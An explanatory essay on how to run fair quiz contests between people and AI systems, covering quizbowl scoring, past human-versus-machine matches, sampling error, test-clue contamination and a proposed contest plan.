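In *Jeopardy!*, everybody who knows the answer tries to press at the same instant, so Watson's quick and consistent press was a great advantage. Quizbowl, a quiz for American schools and colleges, uses buzzers differently. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Quizbowl* that the game is a better way to compare players, human or machine.

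A quizbowl "tossup" is a paragraph of clues about one answer, arranged from hard to easy, and any player may interrupt it to answer. In one example, the first clue is that an opera's librettist played a character at the premiere whose dying wish is a glass of wine. Later clues mention a man with a padlock on his mouth and the trials of Tamino. The last clue is that Mozart wrote the opera and that it is named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. An expert can answer *The Magic Flute* after the first sentence, but most people need the last.

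A correct answer earns 10 points. Under QANTA's version of the rules, the first team to answer wrongly loses 5 and can't try again on that question. A player who is right with probability *p* therefore expects 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points from buzzing first, which is positive when *p* is above one third.

Reflexes still count when two players recognize the same clue at the same word, but such ties are only a small part of the game. At 2.5 words a second, a 120-word question lasts 48 seconds. A player who needs one sentence fewer than a rival may be ten seconds ahead, so a quarter-second difference in reaction time hardly matters.

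Rodriguez and colleagues had held eight public events with such questions since 2015. The table lists the matches whose results they give, and a later match from Carroll's University of Maryland magazine article, *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (2026).

| Year and place | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, US high school championship | Tournament organizers | Tie |
| 2015, University of Washington | Ken Jennings | Machine won |
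| 2016, US high school championship | Strong quiz players | People won 345–145 |
| 2016, research workshop | Winning local high school team | People won |
| 2017, US high school championship | Strong quiz players | Machine won 260–215 |
| 2017, research workshop | Invited team | Machine won |
| 2019, University of Maryland | Four *Jeopardy!* champions | People won 190–160 |

The 2015 match ended in a tie because a programming fault stopped the software before the tiebreaker questions. The two workshops used a system by the company Studio Ousia, and the other matches used the researchers' own.

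Each of these matches is as noisy as the one in 2011. Roger Craig, one of the 2019 champions, guessed that his team would have won about 60 percent of rematches. A comparison on a recent set of questions is more informative. Carroll reports that the Maryland system got about 70 percent right and people got about 55 percent.

Jennings judged his quizbowl defeat differently from his defeat by Watson, saying that the quizbowl program was "legit faster than me, as well as knowing more stuff". Carroll's further claim that Watson could never have competed at quizbowl, because it could consider a question only as a whole, is too strong. The language models in Sung and colleagues' matches also took in a text and returned an answer. The researchers therefore gave them the first clue, then the first two, and so on, and worked out beforehand where each model would buzz. IBM could have done the same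 with Watson, using three to five seconds of computing for each step.

If the model's buzzes are worked out beforehand, the people hear the question but the model doesn't. A better arrangement is to let every player, human or machine, hear the same recording alone and stop it when ready, so that one player's buzzing speed doesn't affect another's score. The *Official Rules* of NAQT, which runs quizbowl tournaments, include a suitable measure called celerity, the fraction of the question still unread when the player buzzes.

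Some simpler methods work less well. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gave GPT-4o the first 75, 50 or 25 percent of Japanese quiz questions and compared its results with those of people using a quiz app. But the people had chosen when to answer, whereas the model had to answer at fixed points. Sung and colleagues asked fifteen people to write down a guess after every clue. One participant called this "remarkably hard", and Sung and colleagues worried that boredom would spoil the answers.

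The penalty for wrong answers should stay, because a contest that counted only right answers would not reveal how often AI systems buzz in with wrong ones. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, 29.4 percent of the AI systems' buzzes were wrong, against 20.0 percent of the people's. One system interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the system's human teammates asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

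### Play enough clues

Testing a model on a large sample of text clues now takes little compute. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B, a free model that fits in a 9 GB file, on 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues from 1984 to 2025 in 4.6 hours on one workstation. The model had to answer every clue and got 67.0 percent right. It did best on science (88 percent) and places (87 percent), and worst on wordplay (58 percent) and Final Jeopardy (48 percent). The wordplay score suggests "Vain" would still be difficult for a model of this size.

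The model got 65 percent on the 8,950 clues that aired after its training. Noever and McKee also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a leading commercial model, which got 96 percent on 300 clues from the whole archive and 95 percent on 300 of the later ones.

With 300 clues, the margin of error around 95 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) ≈ 0.025,

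or 2.5 percentage points. The true figure probably lies between 92.5 and 97.5 percent. That is easily enough to show that Claude Opus 4.8 knows far more than the small model. It is not enough to show that its score barely falls on later clues, because the margin for the difference between the two samples is about 3.3 points. The real change could be a fall of four points or a rise of two. For the small model's 8,950 later clues, the margin is only one point, so its two-point drop is real but small.

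Sample size also matters for the comparison with Watson. Noever and McKee use a figure from O'Leary's recount of the match, in which Watson got 75.4 percent of the clues right. This fits 92 of 122 clues, with a margin of error of almost eight points. Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, report a more precise figure from IBM's own tests, 71.1 percent of 3,508 clues, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. By that figure, Watson was only about four points ahead of the 9 GB model. Even that lead may come from the marking, because Noever and McKee's program compared the wording of answers and rejected some correct ones. They say that having a language model check the rejected answers usually adds three to five points.

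Brown and colleagues could detect differences as small as half a point with a few thousand clues, which seems impossible with a margin of 1.5. The likely explanation is that they gave both versions of Watson the same clues, so only the clues on which the versions disagreed could affect the comparison. If two versions disagree on 2 percent of 3,500 clues, the margin for the difference between them is

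1.96 × √(0.02 / 3,500) ≈ 0.005,

or half a point. A contest should therefore give people and machines the same questions too, although the gain is smaller because they will disagree on many more of them.

### Make sure that nobody has seen the clues

Noever and McKee treat the scores on later clues as their decisive test, because a model that had only memorized old clues from the web should do much worse on new ones. They add that Watson "by construction scores zero" on clues that aired after IBM built it.

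IBM's records contradict this. Brown and colleagues describe three sets of clues: a development set that engineers studied, a training set that the software used to learn its weights, and a test set. Engineers never looked at the last two. The 71.1 percent comes from clues that Watson had not seen. Tesauro and colleagues report that Watson also won most of its sparring games, which used clues from episodes that had not yet aired. It could not have won any of them if it scored zero on new clues. Even the 75.4 percent that Noever and McKee use as Watson's score comes from match clues that were new to it.

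IBM did fix Watson's library in advance, so Watson could not have answered a clue about a later event. The 9 GB model has the same limit because its file doesn't change either. Few clues depend on recent news, which is why both could do well on later episodes.

The result for Claude Opus 4.8 has a different problem, which is that the model may have seen some or all of its 300 later clues in training. Noever and McKee chose those clues, which run from 2025 onward, to postdate the small model's training. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer, and fans post the show's clues on the web. Its score of 95 percent is good evidence that it can answer *Jeopardy!* clues, but weak evidence that it can answer ones it hasn't seen.

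A safer method is to commission new questions and freeze the systems before the questions can leak. IBM accepted a similar rule in 2011. According to Scientific American, its technicians could restore Watson after a malfunction but could change nothing else during or between games. In 2026, QANTA set 17 June, ten days before its first tournament, as the deadline for both final systems and edited questions.

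QANTA's *Computer Rules* also forbid systems to call outside services while they play, which keeps the questions from leaving the venue. The leading commercial models run on their companies' servers, so an organizer who wants to include them has to send the questions to those companies. The organizer should then use each question set in only one contest and do any repeat runs on the same day.

### Decide who may use tools

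In 2011 neither side could search the Internet. That is the right rule for a contest about knowledge, since a person with a search engine doesn't have to remember much. A contest about finding and checking information should give both sides the same search tools and the same time limit. Results from the two kinds of contest belong in separate tables.

QANTA also reduces scores according to system size. Its entries compete in classes of up to 500 MB, up to 6 GB, and larger, and a system of size *S* in a class with limit *C* keeps only the fraction 1 − *S*/*C* of its points. In the 6 GB class, a 1 GB system with 60 points ends with 50, while a 3 GB system with 80 points ends with 40. This serves QANTA's aim of encouraging small programs, but it would make no sense in a comparison with people, which should use the raw score.

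Letting people consult an AI model tests how well they use it, so the results can't show whether the person or the model knows more. Gor and colleagues found that people and AI systems together did better than either alone. But when the human players started with a wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion in 3.9 percent of cases, and they gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7 percent.

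### A sample contest plan

This plan assumes strong human players and enough money to write new questions.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Players | 20 champions of *Jeopardy!* or quizbowl, and three AI systems |
| Channels | The same video and sound of a recorded host for everyone, and no typed text |
| Questions | 800 in all: 200 with speech only, 200 with pictures or video, 200 with music or other sounds, and 200 under new rules |
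| Speed | Each player works alone and may stop the recording to answer |
| Human share | 400 questions each over two days, so ten people answer every question |
| Machine share | All 800 questions, three times on the same day |
| Secrecy | Organizers freeze the AI systems a month before the writers begin |
| Tools | None in the main contest |

Each of the first 600 questions is about 100 words long, with clues that run from hard to easy. A player may stop the recording once and answer, for 10 points if right and −5 if wrong. Nobody learns whether the answer was right. The player then hears the rest of the question and gives a final answer, which earns no points but shows whether the player can answer with all the clues. The other 200 questions are short clues in 40 sets of five, and the host explains a new rule before each set.

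Each person plays for a little under five hours in total, at 50 seconds for a long question and 20 for a short one. Every set of questions should mix the four kinds, so that tiredness affects all four kinds equally.

The writers produce 1,200 questions without trying them on any AI system. Five test players from outside the contest attempt the picture and sound questions without the pictures or sounds, and the editors drop any question that at least three of them get right. An outside company then draws the 800 at random, as an outside company did with the clue sets in 2011. At QANTA's rate of $5 per accepted question, writing all 1,200 would cost $6,000.

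If a machine gets 80 percent right, the margin is 2.8 points over all 800 questions and 5.5 points over the 200 questions of each kind. A ten-point gap between a machine and the typical champion on picture questions would therefore be clear, but a three-point gap would not. Halving the margin for each kind would take four times as many questions. If a machine and one particular champion share 400 questions, and exactly one of them is right on 30 percent of those, the margin for the difference between their scores is about 5.4 points.

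The organizers should publish each player's final accuracy, the share of their early answers that were right, and the average point at which they stopped, because the total score can hide these differences. Suppose a champion answers 280 of the 300 long questions early and gets 230 right, while a machine answers all 300 early and gets 235 right. The champion scores 230 × 10 − 50 × 5 = 2,050 and the machine scores 235 × 10 − 65 × 5 = 2,025. The champion wins by being more careful, although the machine gave more correct early answers.

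After the main contest, each machine answers the 200 speech-only questions again from typed text, in a new session that keeps nothing from the earlier one. If it gets 85 percent from text and 75 percent from speech, difficulty hearing the questions lowers its score by about ten percentage points, which a text-only contest would not have shown. A separate session with search tools can use 200 of the spare questions. Each person answers 40 questions at three minutes each, which takes two hours, and four people answer each question.
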